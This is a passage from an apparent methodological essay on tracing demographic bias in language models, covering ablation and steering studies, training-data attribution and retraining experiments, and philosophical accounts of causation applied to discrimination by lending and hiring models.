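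This also means that an internal difference alone doesn't show that a model treats people differently. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the demographic associations inside models. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that these tests underestimate how differently the models treat people.

A probe can also miss information that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a study of image models that count objects, found activations in the middle layers that strongly affected the answer, although probes could hardly read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from activations that had no effect on the answer. The transplant is therefore worth running even when the probe result is weak.

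### Removing the group from ordinary runs

Ablation can provide evidence that the inferred group influences the output if the model has a measurable gap between groups and removing the group information shrinks it. *Differential Dishonesty* reports such a result for Gemma 2 2B, a small model that gave different answers depending on the user's name. The study measures how far the model's answers depart from its own beliefs across 17 scenarios in healthcare, criminal justice and finance. Ablating a demographic direction derived from the names narrowed the gap between men and women on this measure by 62%.

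*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that four models associated cues such as names and occupations with demographic groups, and that these associations affected the careers and activities the models recommended.

Yan, Wu and Le tried to remove the influence of cues in conversations about films. They averaged the differences between cued and neutral conversations to get a direction *v* of length 1, then changed each activation *h* to

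h′ = h − α(v · h)v.

Setting α to 1 deletes the part of the activation that lies along *v*. Setting α to 5 multiplies that part by −4, which pushes the activation strongly in the opposite direction. The largest effects came from α at 5, so they show that the direction can control the recommendations, but they are larger than deleting it would produce.

When the conversation had cues to race and age, the ablation reduced the share of recommended films associated with a racial group by 0.128 in Qwen3-8B, or about two thirds of a film in each list of five. Ablating a random direction changed the share by only 0.001, so general disruption can't explain the result. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. The ablation also worked better than asking the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes had the reverse effect in Mistral-7B.

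Ablation was less reliable at removing one attribute's effect without affecting another's. In Mistral, ablating the gender direction cut gender-associated films by 0.169 and left race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen, ablating race in conversations that also had age cues reduced race-associated and age-associated films by similar amounts. The subject matter of the cues, rather than an inferred group, could still explain their influence on the output.

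Yan, Wu and Le cite a study of hiring, which is closer to the decisions that concern most investigators. In that study, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that neutralising the directions for protected attributes worked better than instructing the model to avoid bias. The directions came from attributes that the researchers had labelled, so they are easier to interpret than differences between whole conversations.

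### Why ablating one component may do nothing

In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) looked for individual neurons responsible for stereotypes in GPT-2 Small. The test sentences came in versions such as "The Hispanic is usually dirty" and "The Hispanic is usually clean". D'Souza scored each neuron by how much more strongly it responded to the stereotypical version than to the others, then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, one at a time.

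The ablations reduced the likelihood of the stereotype by an average of only 0.01% to 0.03%. The thesis reports the largest reduction as 2.38% in its text and 0.71% in its results table, but both figures are small. Between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely.

The method of choosing neurons may be part of the problem. The score divides one activation by another, and some scores exceeded 700,000, which can only happen if the activation in the denominator was close to zero. Many of the chosen neurons may therefore have scored highly because they were barely active on the other sentences, not because they specialised in stereotypes.

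D'Souza also tried a better method that selected the neurons that mattered most to a probe for stereotypes. Removing about 5% of the neurons reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. But ablating high-impact neurons in Llama 3.2 1B only lowered the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotype from 58.2% to 57.7%. A model with no preference would score 50%.

The thesis attributes this to redundancy. Each layer adds to the activations instead of replacing them, so when one component is ablated, others can still supply the same information. A probe could identify stereotypical sentences 73% of the time from GPT-2's initial word representations, before any layer had processed them, so later layers can reconstruct what an ablation removed. The probe may instead have detected information the model doesn't use, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

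Redundancy also occurs outside stereotypes. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B a task through examples in the prompt. A probe could identify the task perfectly from single positions in the text, but transplanting the activation at one of those positions did not transfer the task at any of the model's 28 layers.

Researchers can test for redundancy by ablating or transplanting components in sets of increasing size and comparing each set with random sets of the same size. If the gap starts to shrink only once the set is large, redundancy is a good explanation for the earlier failures. If it shrinks just as much with random sets, the model is probably losing its ability to do the task. As with erasure, an unchanged gap is evidence against the group's influence only if newly trained probes can no longer detect the inferred group.

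The result can also depend on the language of the test. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tested three models on stereotypes about six kinds of social category. One question described a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab by phone and asked who was uncomfortable with the phone. When the text said that the grandson was struggling, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named him in English, Spanish and Turkish, but named the grandfather in Dutch.

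The researchers used one set of questions to select sparse autoencoder features and another to test the effects of ablating them. Some ablations reduced bias and others increased it. Only 6% to 18% of the features had consistent effects across languages, and none had consistent effects across social categories. Features that were consistent across languages had larger effects with one set of autoencoders, but not with the others. If an ablation reduces age bias in English, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would reduce age bias in Dutch, or gender bias in any language.

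Tumurchuluun and colleagues also found that probes detected stereotypes best in the middle layers, while the activations with the most influence on the output came at the very end of the model. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart. The late peak is partly expected, since the last activations contain the answer itself, but an investigator who ablated only the layer where a probe did best could easily miss where the information affects the output.

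### Removing features that do other work

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether ablation can remove a stereotype without stopping a model from recognising groups. They had Gemma-2-9B assign races and genders to names and professions, and education levels to professions. A model should be able to identify a name as typically Asian, but there is no good reason for it to assign a race to engineers.

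They chose which sparse autoencoder features to ablate in two ways. Attribution selects the features that contribute most to the probability of the model's answer, and correlation selects the features whose activity correlates most with a particular group. With each method, they set the top 100 features per layer to zero. They measured race and gender bias as the distance between the model's labels for professions and an even split, and education bias as the distance between the labels and US labour statistics.

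| Features ablated | Change in bias | Change in accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, chosen by attribution on names | −6.1% (gender) | +0.8% |
| Race, chosen by attribution on names | −34.2% (race) | −2.1% |
| Education, chosen by attribution | +75.5% (education) | Not applicable |
| Education, chosen by correlation | About −31% (education) | Not applicable |

The results for race and gender suggest that the model can lose some of its stereotypes about professions and still recognise names. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and name recognition depend on different mechanisms. For race, though, the ablations did not separate the two cleanly. Ablating features chosen by correlation on professions reduced accuracy on names by 14.5% and hardly improved bias. Ablating only the features that both methods had chosen could increase racial bias by more than 95%. Even the most successful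 ablation made the model's labels more skewed for janitors and carpenters, though less skewed for engineers and sheriffs.

The ablation went wrong for education because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession. The ablated features had evidently helped it tell professions apart. Shan and Mueller found that the features chosen by attribution responded to formal and technical language rather than to mentions of social groups. They suggest that the model uses such language as a proxy for competence, and associates competence with particular groups.

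A less encouraging explanation is that the ablation removed general information about professions in every task. A model without that information would spread its racial labels evenly and get a perfect score for race. Of the three tasks, only the education task has correct answers that depend on the profession, so only that task would show the loss. Accuracy on names doesn't rule this out, because a model could lose information about what engineers do and still recognise names.

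As a control, researchers should test abilities that use the same information for a legitimate purpose. After ablating features to reduce stereotypes about professions, for example, they should check that the model can still describe each profession and its requirements. For the lender's model, they should check that its predictions still respond correctly to income and past repayment.

### What a steering direction represents

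Even a direction that passes all these checks may not represent what its name suggests. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace, a direction-like part of the activations, in three models that had to judge whether sums were correct. Changing it could turn wrong judgments into right ones, so it seemed to represent whether the sum was correct. But on new examples, probes of the subspace predicted the model's upcoming answer perfectly and the sum's correctness no better than chance. The subspace encoded the model's answer, so the researchers had been steering the answer directly.

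The mortgage vector could have the same problem. Tripathy and Buckmann measured it at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to approve or deny the application. If the names shift that decision even slightly, the average difference between them will include a small push towards one answer. Multiplying it by 40 could then reverse a decision without the model treating the applicant as a member of another race.

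Suppose steering a model with a vector changes its decisions about applicants. An investigator can test whether the vector represents the applicant's inferred group by steering with it again and asking a different question, such as which group the applicant probably belongs to. If it does represent the group, the answer should change. The investigator can also subtract the part of the vector that separates approvals from denials among applicants with names of the same race, then steer with the rest. If the decisions no longer change, the vector was probably acting on the decision rather than on an inferred group.

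## Tracing the stereotype to training data and society

If a model infers from a name that an applicant is a woman and lowers her score as a result, the association between women and low scores may still have nothing to do with society. In Wu and Xiao's simulation, for example, models favoured one of two arbitrary groups. To show that the association reflects a social stereotype, an investigator has to trace it to the texts the model learned from and the society that produced them.

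### Three ways the pattern gets into the data

Johnson describes three ways in which a program's training examples could come to link old age with being bad with computers:

- Unrepresentative sample: the programmer collects examples at a library on the day high-school students are teaching social media to residents of an assisted living facility. The sample has too many tech-savvy young people and too many elderly people who struggle.
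- Biased labels: the person labelling the examples is prejudiced and marks elderly people as bad with computers even when they aren't.
- Accurate record: elderly people in general really are more likely to be bad with computers, perhaps because of structural discrimination, and careful data collection records this.

These explanations predict different things about the data and the model.

| Origin | Data compared with the population | What would correct the data |
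|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sample | Exaggerated difference, though each label is right | Sampling at random |
| Biased labels | Exaggerated difference, because some labels are wrong | Testing the same people's skills |
| Accurate record | Same difference | Nothing, since the data are already correct |

A model trained on the library sample or the prejudiced labels will misclassify too many elderly people in the wider population. If it is trained on the accurate record instead, it can get the group averages right, and checking those averages then won't reveal a problem.

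Language models mostly learn from text rather than labelled examples, but similar distinctions apply. Writers may leave out some members of a group, describe the group inaccurately, or accurately describe its position in an unequal society, and all three can happen at once.

### Resemblance to human stereotypes

The weakest evidence for a social origin is that a model's associations resemble people's. Johnson cites a 2017 study of word embeddings by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The embeddings in the study, trained on 840 billion words of web text, linked women's names with family more than careers, and typically African-American names with unpleasant words, much as people do in tests of implicit bias.

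Johnson thinks online language is a plausible source of the stereotype, and notes that people search Google for "Is my son gifted?" two and a half times as often as "Is my daughter gifted?" But the embeddings didn't learn from search queries, so this shows only that the stereotype is common online.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, made a much larger comparison. They had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from the story. The researchers kept an association between attributes *a* and *b* if it was statistically significant and its lift was at least 2, where

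lift = Pr(b | a) / Pr(b).

In a study of 23 models, 247 people in the UK judged which of the 1,580 associations found reinforced harmful stereotypes. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All 23 disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 linked business, finance and law with Jewish characters.

A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models inherited them from shared alignment methods and from shared data used in pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They may be right, but they didn't test this, and the overlap could have other causes. The same three models extracted the attributes from every story, so if they filled gaps with stereotypes, those stereotypes would appear in the results for all 23 models that wrote stories.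 The researchers validated the extraction, which makes this less of a worry.

Some of the associations may also be accurate. Every model linked low income with little education. Raters judged this harmful, and Le Jeune and colleagues point out that a real pattern can still reinforce an unfair generalisation. A resemblance between a model's associations and patterns in society therefore isn't enough to determine whether the model reproduces a real pattern accurately or exaggerates it, or which stage of training produced the association. The match Hofmann and colleagues found between dialect associations and a 1933 survey is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it has the same limitation.

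The differences between languages are more informative. About half of the harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages. English prompts often produced stories about poorly educated Latin American immigrants, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries. We should expect this pattern if models learn stereotypes from what people write. However, the language of a prompt also affects where the story takes place, so a model could be using facts about that place.

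### Counting associations in the training text

Some developers publish their training text, which lets researchers check whether a model's associations match it. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied OLMo 7B and its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had OLMo and two further-trained versions write over 3 million texts about people in these occupations.

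The pretrained model's outputs correlated strongly with the corpus and exaggerated its imbalance. On average, an occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split in Dolma and 35 points away in the model's texts, equivalent to a 75–25 split becoming 85–15.

Women also made up a smaller share of occupational mentions in Dolma than of workers in the same occupations in US labour statistics, so the corpus doesn't accurately reflect who does which job. This could be because people write about working women less often or because they describe occupations in male terms regardless of who does them, but word counts can't distinguish between the two.

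Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed the match over time. They used pairs of sentences such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded which a model found more probable. To measure how strongly two words go together in the corpus, they used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log [ Pr(u, v) / (Pr(u) Pr(v)) ].

The pointwise mutual information of two words is zero if they appear together as often as chance predicts. If "Italy" appears with "lazy" twice as often as chance predicts, and with "diligent" only as often as chance predicts, then the stereotypical association is stronger by log 2.

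At the start of training, the models' preferences did not correlate positively with these differences. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was consistently significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, even after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. Bias in OLMo 2 1B rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining. This timing fits the idea that models learn stereotypes from word patterns, but the models were also learning almost everything else about language during that period.

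Counts also don't capture what a sentence means, so "It's a myth that Italians are lazy" adds to the same total as a sentence calling Italians lazy. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) address part of this problem by finding mentions of a group in web text and classifying how positively or negatively each passage portrays the group.

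Models don't always copy the frequencies in their training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into Spanish, French and Italian and have to choose masculine or feminine forms. In 221 of the 243 cases where one system chose the masculine in Spanish, the masculine was also the more common form of that term in the training data. Yet none of the systems closely followed the data term by term. They seem to have learned a general preference for the masculine, which a researcher looking for the source of one particular association would miss.

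### How later training changes the association

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example answers and on preferences between answers. This post-training can add, hide or reverse an association, so the associations in a finished model's outputs may differ from those in its pretraining text.

Thaler and colleagues found that the bias reversed in OLMo 7B Instruct, the version trained on both example answers and preference data, which over-represented women in most occupations. The gendered associations in the example answers were still 61% male, though more balanced than those in Dolma. The researchers suspect that the preference data also contributed, because the rejected answers were more skewed towards men than the accepted ones. Their comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model completed sentences while the later versions answered questions.

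In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B after each stage of post-training. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the pretrained model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

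The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were male. Neither figure explains the shift, and an investigator who looked only at those counts would have predicted the wrong direction for most of these occupations.

The stereotypes about particular jobs remained, though. If a pretrained model makes 50% of artists and 2% of carpenters female, multiplying the odds of being female by 3.14 raises those shares to 76% and 6%, so carpenters are still overwhelmingly male. An audit that measured only the overall share of women would not detect the difference between jobs.

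Yahia and colleagues found much smaller effects of post-training. They transplanted activations between the pretrained and post-trained versions of three small models, and the transplants restored stereotypical preferences about as well as a model's own activations did. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. These results don't contradict Gadhia and colleagues', because choosing between sentences is a different task from inventing a character. Sun and colleagues found that alignment reduced explicit bias but increased implicit bias, which is another reason to specify which transition a study measured.

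### Changing the text and training again

A correlation between stereotypes in a corpus and bias in a model can't rule out some other property of the text as the cause. Researchers can test this by altering the text and retraining the model, but few have done so for social bias, mainly because of the cost.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated only a short stretch of OLMo 2's pretraining to limit the computation needed. They tested whether the model could tell which of two workers a pronoun referred to, and selected sentences that it got right only when the pronoun fitted a stereotype. In the documents from that stretch that mentioned the relevant professions, they changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender. They then resumed training from the model saved just before that stretch, with the same document order and other settings.

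The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in the 1B and 7B models, for both male- and female-dominated professions. The researchers compared these models with ones retrained on the original documents, so their selection of biased sentences can't explain the difference. They also ran each version three times, because identical training runs gave slightly different results. Their findings agree with those of an earlier experiment in *Pythia* (2023), which swapped pronouns late in pretraining.

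This is direct evidence that the text affects the bias. However, the smaller model trained on the new documents for only 500 steps and the larger one for 150, both early in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a finished model's bias comes from such documents. The same researchers ran a similar test on facts, removing documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". Accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above a simple baseline, so earlier documents or less direct evidence must also have contributed.

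In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) retrained models from scratch, using a small model that takes about 30 hours of processor time to train, compared with over 500 for BERT, a widely used older model. Male words made up 2.07% of its training corpus and female words 1.03%. The researchers balanced the corpus by adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which clearly reduced the model's preference for stereotypical sentences. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced it only slightly, so the extra text alone wasn't responsible. The result held across four random seeds, which set a model's starting state and other chance elements of training.

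Deleting toxic sentences also reduced bias, and by more than deleting the same number of harmless ones. But when another language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, bias hardly fell. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced biases of its own. Another possibility is that the polite versions still expressed the same stereotypes.

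Chance variation can easily look like an effect of the training data. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining text. Five were trained on different mixtures of two corpora and preferred the stereotypical sentence between 60.97% and 63.49% of the time on one benchmark. Their scores didn't rise or fall steadily as the proportions changed. On the same benchmark, ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. With that much variation, the highest and lowest scores of five models trained on identical text would typically differ by about 2 points, so most of the 2.5-point difference between the mixtures could be chance.

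Some researchers continue training an existing model on balanced text instead of training a new one from scratch. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) does this with paired examples, such as a man programming at a computer and a woman doing the same. Success would show that new data can weaken an association, but not that the original data created it.

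### Attributing a stereotype to particular documents

Training-data attribution tries to identify which documents influenced an output. In its simplest form, the influence of a document *z* is the change in some output *f* when the developer trains without it:

influence(z) = f(trained on D) − f(trained on D without z),

where *D* is the whole corpus. For a stereotype, *f* could be how much a name swap changes a hiring score. Retraining once for every document is impossible, so researchers estimate the influence, often from how each document would push the model's internal numbers during training. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) notes that even these estimates are expensive for large models.

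*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked its attribution estimates against models retrained from scratch and found strong agreement, but it tested facts and writing style, not stereotypes. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, gives toxic output as an example of what such methods could trace. Published work that traces a social stereotype to individual pretraining documents is hard to find.

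Redundancy is a problem here, as it was for ablating single neurons. If ten thousand documents contain the same association, each has almost no influence on its own, so an investigator should remove or edit documents in groups.

### What a full test would hold fixed

The retraining experiments above measured associations with pronouns or named groups. To show that a proxy carries a stereotype, researchers would have to measure the effect of swapping the proxy before and after changing the training text.

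For the colleague who judges Jan by Jan's trust in Fox News, we can imagine a language model that makes the same transition. Researchers would train it on three versions of a corpus:

- the original text
- a version in which elderly people are no more likely than others to be bad with computers, with passages about Fox News viewers and computers left alone
- a version that removes any direct link between Fox News viewers and being bad with computers, with passages about the elderly left alone

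If mentioning Fox News has much less effect after the edit about the elderly, the model was relying on the stereotype about age. If only the edit about viewers reduces the effect, the model had learned a direct link. Both edits might reduce it, since a model can use both the stereotype and the direct link.

The versions should have the same amount of text, in the same order, and mention Fox News and elderly people equally often. The model's design, random seeds and post-training should stay the same. An equally large edit on an unrelated subject would show how much any rewriting changes the results. The researchers should also check that the model still associates Fox News with older viewers, because losing that association could by itself make the effect disappear.

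Each version needs several training runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as they did on another of Yahia and colleagues' benchmarks, detecting a 2-point change with 80% probability takes about six runs per version, and detecting a 1-point change takes about 23. Repeating training this many times is practical with very small models, but not with the largest ones.

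Retraining can show whether a model learned a stereotype from its training text, but tracing the stereotype from the text to society takes outside evidence. In Jan's case, researchers could compare what the corpus implies about elderly people's computer skills with a representative survey that tests those skills. If the corpus implied a much larger gap between elderly and younger people than the survey found, that would point to selective or prejudiced writing. If the gaps matched, the text would be an accurate record, and explaining the gap would require studying who had access to computers, training and computer-based jobs.

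## Deciding what counts as the cause

Suppose an investigator has shown that an applicant's district changes a model's prediction, that the model infers a group from the district, and that the inferred group affects the output, and has used retraining to trace the association to the training text. Five things could then be called "the cause": the district, the inferred group, the learned association, the training data and the social practice behind the data. All five may be causes. If so, further measurement won't single one out, and the choice depends on what somebody wants to explain.

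### Almost everything makes a difference

On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X is a cause of Y if, in some circumstances, intervening on X alone would change Y. The two lending models show that this test is easy to pass.

Living in district D lowers the prediction by 0.30 in both version A and version B, but in version A, 0.20 of that drop comes from the model's estimate of the applicant's group. Suppose version A learned from prejudiced text to associate group 1 with default, and version B learned from a year when residents of D had unusual trouble repaying. The table shows what would happen to the drop for living in D and to the gap between the groups' average predictions.

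| Intervention | Version A: drop | Version A: gap | Version B: drop | Version B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Put the same district on every form | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the estimated probability at 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Retrain without the prejudiced text | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Retrain without the unusual year | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
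| Mix the groups evenly across districts | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The last row assumes that version A knows about the move, so it estimates a probability of 0.5 for everybody.

All five candidates pass the test in version A. In version B, the prejudiced text has no effect, so the test is enough to show that version B doesn't use a stereotype about group 1. Segregation causes the gap between the groups in both versions, but it contributes to the drop for living in D only in version A. The question "Did segregation cause the bias?" therefore can't be answered until someone specifies whether "the bias" means the gap or the drop.

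The test also counts things as causes that nobody would mention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a landlord turns away a tenant because of her religion, which she learned from her parents, who learned it from theirs. The landlord would not have refused her without the grandparents' teaching, but it would be odd to say that the landlord refused her because of that teaching. The usual "but for" version of the test can also miss real causes. If two attention heads could each produce an effect alone, it would count neither as a cause.

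### How much detail a cause should have

Other criteria rank the causes that pass. One is proportionality, which favours the cause with the right amount of detail. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. The proportional cause is that the object was red. "Crimson" is too specific, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet object, and "coloured" is too general, since it would have ignored a blue one.

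In version B, the proportional cause of a low prediction is living in D. A particular street would be too specific, and having an address would be too general. Now suppose the form in version A also gives a first name, which the model uses to estimate the probability of group 1. An applicant from another district can then lose points because of her name, so the proportional cause is the inferred group. The group is like red, and the district and the name are like crimson and scarlet. This holds only for the part of the drop that runs through the inferred group, because the other 0.10 depends on the district itself. If the district is the only cue on the form, ordinary applications give no reason to choose between the district and the inferred group as the cause.

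Proportionality can also favour a narrower category. In *Social Dependence*, Bernstein applies it to a lawsuit against Hughes Helicopter by a Black woman who said that the company didn't promote Black women. The court found no sex discrimination, because the company had promoted women, and no race discrimination, because it had promoted Black men. Bernstein argues that being a Black woman was the cause with the right level of detail. A model audit can repeat the court's mistake by checking race and sex separately. Suppose a model takes 8 points off only Black women's scores. With equal numbers in each group, the audit will correctly report a race gap of 4 points and a sex gap of 4 points, but these figures don't show that only Black women lose points.

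Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that criteria like this one recommend explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. An example of the second kind is "the application had some feature that lowers its score", which matches low scores perfectly but explains nothing. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reformulates proportionality to avoid problems with earlier versions. Whether or not the reformulation succeeds, an investigator can guard against empty causes by requiring that a candidate be identifiable by something other than its effect on the output. The "correctness" subspace that turned out to encode the model's own upcoming answer would fail this requirement.

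### Which relationship survives a change of circumstances

Woodward also ranks causal relationships by stability, or how well they hold up when background conditions change. In Wu and Xiao's simulation, the proxy fields' effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unstable because it depended on whether the categories appeared as numbers or letters. This instability is a reason to name the numbering as the cause.

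If the two groups spread evenly across the lender's districts, the district's effect in version A falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The effect of the inferred group stays the same, since every rise of 0.3 in the estimated probability still counts 0.10 against the applicant. In version B the district's effect doesn't change. Judged by stability under this change, the better candidate for the cause is the inferred group in version A and the district in version B.

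A different change would give a different ranking. New repayment records would shrink the district's effect in version B, which learned from one bad year, but they might do little to version A's prejudice, which came from text. Anyone who calls a cause stable should therefore specify which changes they mean. A lender who plans to use the model in one town for six months has some reason to call the district the cause in both versions.

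### What set the system up

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone moves a computer mouse and the cursor moves, the triggering cause is the mouse's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor.

The address on the form is a trigger in both versions of the lender's model. In version A, it raises the estimated probability of group 1, which then triggers the lower prediction. The structuring causes differ more. Version A's include the learned association, the prejudiced text that produced it, and the segregation that made an address informative about group membership. Version B's include the weight on the district and the bad year that led to that weight. A social stereotype helped to set up only version A.

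The distinction between triggers and structuring causes matters most for the biases that Johnson calls truly implicit. No step of the nearest-neighbour program represents the stereotype, so the stereotype can't be a trigger, but it can still be a structuring cause. Anyone who counts only triggers as causes must say that the stereotype had nothing to do with the program's conclusions about elderly people.

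For version B, difference-making, proportionality and stability under a change in the population all point to the district as the cause. For version A, they don't all point to the same cause. The district triggers the whole drop, but the inferred group better describes two thirds of it, and the text explains why the inferred group counts against anyone.

### The objection that race can't be varied alone

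All of this treats group membership and the district as separate variables. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this is a mistake about what social groups are.

They challenge modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism that we could change without affecting the others. A graph of the Berkeley admissions data has an arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. If modularity holds, we could erase the first arrow without changing what "sex" means or its direct effect on admission.

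Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test this idea on religion. They think attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, rather than causes or effects of being Catholic. The relation is constitutive, like the relation between a water molecule and its atoms. Causes come before their effects, whereas constituents make something what it is at a given moment. If we drew Mass as an effect of Catholicism and replaced it with Saturday service at a synagogue for every Catholic, modularity would require Catholicism to stay the same.

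Their claim is about Catholics as a category, so it is consistent with an individual Catholic skipping Mass. Similarly, one woman can apply to study mathematics, but people's view of mathematics as a male subject is still part of what the categories of sex mean in our society.

Their argument for extending this to sex and race uses an example about earlobes. An admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it isn't the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social significance. They would have some if society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities. So the patterns shown in the graph as *effects* of sex are what make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, and imagining them away changes what we are asking about.

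If proxies such as names, schools and districts partly constitute race, no swap can isolate the effect of race. For example, replacing "Jamal" with "Greg" on a résumé leaves Howard University, a historically Black university, which may now suggest something different about the applicant.

Some of an investigator's findings hold despite the objection. If editing a name changes a model's output, the name made a difference, whatever race is. A researcher can also set Version A's estimate *q*, a number inside a program, to any value without changing anyone's place in society. But the objection casts doubt on the further inference from "the name caused the output" or "the inferred group caused the output" to "her race caused the output". Lawyers, journalists and the people affected usually want to draw that inference.

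### Perceptions, bundles and signals

Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that studies of discrimination should treat the decision-maker's perception of race, rather than race itself, as the cause. An experimenter can change that perception by changing a name.

An argument in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?* (Singh and Wodak, 2024) supports this approach. In their example, an employer rejects Jamal because his name sounds Black. Jamal is Black in one case and white in the other, but the employer thinks and acts the same way in both. Jamal's actual race can't explain the rejection when the employer is wrong about it, so the employer's attitudes must. Since the cases are otherwise identical, Singh and Wodak conclude that the employer's attitudes are the better explanation in both. Courts disagree about cases where the discriminator is mistaken. One sided with FedEx against Nathanial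 Burrage, a Black employee whose colleagues had harassed him as a "Mexican", ruling that the law didn't cover a mistaken perception of national origin.

This argument applies well to models because a model can use only the cues it receives. One in five residents of D belongs to group 0, and version A lowers their scores by the same amount as their neighbours'. The inferred group, rather than actual membership, explains both reductions.

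There are objections to replacing race with perception in every case. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that race can also affect hiring through qualifications, if earlier discrimination denied someone an education. That effect doesn't depend on the current employer's perception. Bernstein gives the example of Sunita, a Dalit woman in India whose caste limits whom she can marry. People perceive her as Dalit because she was born into that category, and Bernstein considers her birth into it the better explanation of those limits.

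The remaining objection is that perceptions may be as hard to separate as the things perceived. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that perceiving someone's race often changes how a decision-maker perceives the rest of the file. They also find that researchers sometimes hold a feature fixed while seeming to regard it as part of what people perceive when they perceive race. This would be an error if the researchers were trying to measure the full effect of perceived race. It makes sense only if they think people who share the feature deserve equal treatment, a moral view they seldom state.

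With a language model, unlike a human employer, a researcher can steer the representation of the applicant's inferred group without changing the text, then check whether the model's internal assessment of the applicant's school also changes. If it does, there is no single correct way to divide the effect between the group and the school.

In 2016, Sen and Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks". The sticks include name, dialect and neighbourhood, and an experiment changes one or more of them. Weinberger objects that this doesn't explain why changing a particular stick tests for racial discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan kept only names that people associated with a race, which suggests the names mattered because of the information they carried about race.

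Weinberger therefore treats the name as a signal of the category. The experimenter leaves the category alone, sets the signal to the value it would have had if the category had been different, and observes the outcome. Kohler-Hausmann had imagined a society of Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals, who must step off the pavement to let them pass. She argued that an observer who studied the effects of capes would misunderstand the society. Weinberger agrees but replies that lending a Non-Royal a cape and stick is still a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently.

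Some experiments block a signal without changing it. Grogger and Ridgeway compared the drivers whom police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, when a driver's race would be harder to see. A larger racial disparity by day would be evidence that the police were using race.

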